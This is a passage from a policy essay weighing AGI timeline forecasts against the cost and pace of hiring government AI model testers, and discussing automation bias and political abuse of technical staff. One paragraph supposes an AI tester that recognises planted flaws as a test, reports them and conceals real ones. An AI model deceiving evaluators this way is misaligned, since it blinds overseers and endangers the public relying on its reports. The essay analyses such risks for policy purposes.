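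The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting speedup. Kokotajlo treats a current speedup of 4% as roughly the lowest plausible figure, and starting there delays the date only to about spring 2030. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, the date would be early 2030 with his other guesses unchanged, and late 2033 or early 2034 with the 4% starting point. His estimate of the doubling time relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who, as the forecasters acknowledge, probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

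The same update compares events with *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of very fast progress. Depending on the measure, progress has run at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would push the dates back.

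The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a much harder milestone. Its definition of AGI requires a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records.

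Even this panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming that it arrives before 2100, or roughly 20% overall. The panel may also be too cautious. In spring 2026, its median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would be 80% reliable at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

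Suppose an agency with a funded post decides on 1 January 2027 to hire a model tester for classified work. At the average federal pace, a candidate would accept after 55 days. At the clearance speed of early 2026, she could do useful classified work about 172 days after that, in mid-August. She would be too late for an automated coder that arrived in mid-2027 but about nine months early for one that arrived in spring 2028. If Lifland's April forecast is right, she could be too early, because a two-year appointment would end in spring 2029, more than a year before his median date.

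Individual hires can arrive in time under all but the shortest AGI forecasts, if the agency already has the funding and the position. A large new programme is less likely to be ready in time, since the Tech Force took 11 months to put about 500 people to work. Graduates of a new academy would certainly arrive too late.

AGI is also a misleading deadline for building this capacity. Models that could hack into computer networks appeared in spring 2026, well before any system met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, and officials needed people who could test those models. Someone who starts work after the first automated coder arrives can still help with later decisions, though rapid progress will make some of their knowledge outdated. If important new models appear every month and a thorough test takes two months, a testing office also has to leave some models untested or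 test several at once.

If the long forecasts are right, delay is hardly a problem. A 30-year-old who joined in 2027 would be 50 in 2047 and could be running the office. Most of today's recruits would have left by then, but they would have had years to improve public services and teach their successors. That is a good reason to hire specialists, but it rests on their usefulness for ordinary AI and has little to do with AGI.

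### Whether anyone would listen

Specialists can be hired in time and still have no effect on decisions, as CAISI's small part in those of mid-2026 suggests. The direct cost of ignoring them is low. A team of 25 people at $200,000 each a year would cost $20 million over a four-year presidential term.

There are two larger drawbacks. Officials can point to a testing office to suggest that a model is safe, even if they never read the results. The specialists could also have done useful work elsewhere, perhaps making models safer at a lab or university. That loss doesn't appear in the government's accounts, but it should count if the aim is to help the public.

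The best reply is that officials who ignore specialists now may want their help later. A government can dismiss specialists in weeks but needs many months to hire and clear new ones, so keeping a team together preserves the chance to use it. In 2026 the administration wanted skills it had let go a year earlier. But the same events weaken the argument, because officials who see no use for specialists may not keep them until they are needed.

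### Whether AI would replace the specialists

If AI can do most technical work, it could write the government's tests, run them and explain the results, perhaps better than any official. The government might then need access to good AI more than it needs technical staff.

In the UK Government Office for Science's "Transformation Economy" scenario, AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029 onwards, and large companies can operate with few people. Entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors, while demand for experienced experts holds up. If this pattern holds, programmes for early-career technologists would lose their value sooner than programmes for senior ones. That would create a problem later, because senior experts start out in early-career jobs.

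People in the same future still approve the most important strategic decisions, but they overrule AI less and less. Pavel and colleagues discuss this tendency, known as automation bias, to defer to a machine's judgement even when it is wrong. It is more common when people must decide quickly or can't easily check the answer. A president with one afternoon to respond to an AI-enabled attack would face both conditions.

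The source of the government's AI also matters. If the government used a company's current model to judge that company's next one, the same flaw might affect both. Some developers plan to have AI systems help design and oversee more advanced systems, and Pavel and colleagues warn that errors in this process could compound.

Using models from rival companies would help only if the models made different mistakes. If two AI testers each miss 10% of dangerous flaws and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the flaws will get past both. If they miss the same flaws, 10% will still get through.

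Human testers are useful here if they catch flaws that the AI testers miss. It's reasonable to doubt that they would, because someone who can't follow a model's work will struggle to find its mistakes. The Government Office for Science expects AI systems to become harder to evaluate as they become more capable. That would make checking more important, but officials would be less likely to do it well.

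People can still check some kinds of work that they couldn't do themselves. An official could plant known flaws in a model to see whether an AI tester finds them, compare answers from competing systems, or require a mathematical proof that simple software can verify. These checks would need a few people who understand the methods rather than hundreds of programmers. But an AI tester like those in "Take-Off" might recognise the planted flaws as a test, report them, and conceal the real ones.

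The government will therefore probably need a small independent group for longer than it needs a large technical workforce. It would stop needing the group if AI became so trustworthy that checking it was pointless, or so far beyond human understanding that checking it was impossible. In the second case, the government would need other protections, such as limits on what AI could control, and would probably want technical advice on setting those limits before it lost the ability to judge.

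### Whether the government would use its specialists well

Technical staff make a government better at whatever it tries to do, even if its aims are harmful. A data scientist who can detect fraudulent benefit claims could also help identify the president's critics. A government with its own AI engineers could start an AGI project more easily than one that had to rely on companies.

In two of the futures Pavel and colleagues describe, international competition ends badly. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China develop roughly equal AGI, and their rivalry leaves little room to cooperate on safety. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears falling permanently behind and takes drastic action, perhaps by threatening to seize Taiwan. If American specialists widened their country's lead, they could make that kind of conflict more likely.

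Technical experts in government could also make war less likely. Pavel and colleagues note that countries may go to war over what they believe AGI can do, even if they are wrong. An official who can show the president that a rival's claimed breakthrough is exaggerated might prevent a dangerous overreaction. But the official would have to be right, and a president who wanted a race might prefer an adviser who confirmed the threat.

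Governments would also need technical staff to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a future in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each government would have to check whether companies and the other government were keeping to limits on AI development. People who can check this could also help a government race to build superintelligence, so the effect of hiring them depends heavily on who is in power.

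It is harder to say whether technical talent in government would help against abuse of power at home. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that one political leader or faction could use AI for its own advantage. Leaders have traditionally needed many people to carry out their plans, and some of those people refuse, as the 21 technologists who resigned from the US DOGE Service did in 2025. A leader with AGI might need far fewer people and so face fewer refusals. In "Authoritarian Advantage", AGI could also give autocrats the honest advice that their subordinates are afraid to offer.

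This suggests that human specialists are a check on abuse as well as a possible tool for it. The check is weak because a leader can replace those who resign with more willing people.

Formal rules could strengthen it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that technical staff should have the power to trigger an emergency pause, formal ways to dissent, and better whistleblower protection. It also proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to block key decisions, such as training a new model. These protections need experts in or near the government, so they partly answer the objection. But a government that intends to abuse its power would have strong reasons to reject them or fill the board with loyalists.

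Another reply is that keeping the government ignorant wouldn't stop a determined abuser, who could hire staff or contractors after taking office. Refusing to build capacity would delay them somewhat, which could be valuable in a crisis, but it would also leave better governments without help in the meantime. The risk also depends on the type of specialist, since model testers add less to a government's power over its citizens than engineers who build surveillance systems. But testers aren't harmless, because those who measure which models are best at hacking also know which ones to use for an attack.

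In the invented example, this objection can turn standing staff from the most robust choice into the least. Suppose there is a fifth future in which the government uses AI to abuse its power. Standing staff are worth −10 to the public in that future, and doing nothing is still worth 0. Contractors are worth −6, because some companies refuse to take part, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of its technology. The largest regrets across all five futures are then 10 for standing staff, 8 for doing nothing and 6 for contractors.

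Different numbers would give a different answer. It may be reasonable to give a future with an abusive government less weight because it is unlikely, but that requires a judgement about probability, which robust methods were supposed to make unnecessary. An advocate who calls hiring robust should at least say whether the futures considered include an abusive government, and whether the values assigned to outcomes are those of the public or of the people in power.

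### What 2023–2025 can show

The AI Talent Surge and the cuts that followed tested only whether technical capacity survives politics. AGI did not exist in those years by any demanding definition, so nobody could observe whether specialists helped a government deal with it.

The episode also involved only one country and one change of administration. Many of the roughly 250 recruits left for the same reasons, so their departures are closer to one observation than to 250. It is impossible to tell from one case how much the new president's aims and the recruits' probationary status each mattered, or how often the two will coincide again.

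A rough calculation shows that one transition is weak evidence of how likely a new administration is to lose most of its AI specialists. Suppose that before 2025 someone considered every chance from 0% to 100% equally likely. After seeing the loss happen in one transition, their 95% range would be about 16% to 99%. In the original invented example, the best choice was staff below 57%, contractors between 57% and 75%, and nothing above 75%. All three choices would therefore remain plausible, even if losing specialists were the same as ignoring them.

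New presidents don't always get rid of the technologists they inherit. The US Digital Service lasted through the changes of president in 2017 and 2021 before it became the home of DOGE. But it mostly repaired public services, and an office that could delay the release of a valuable AI model would probably have more powerful enemies.
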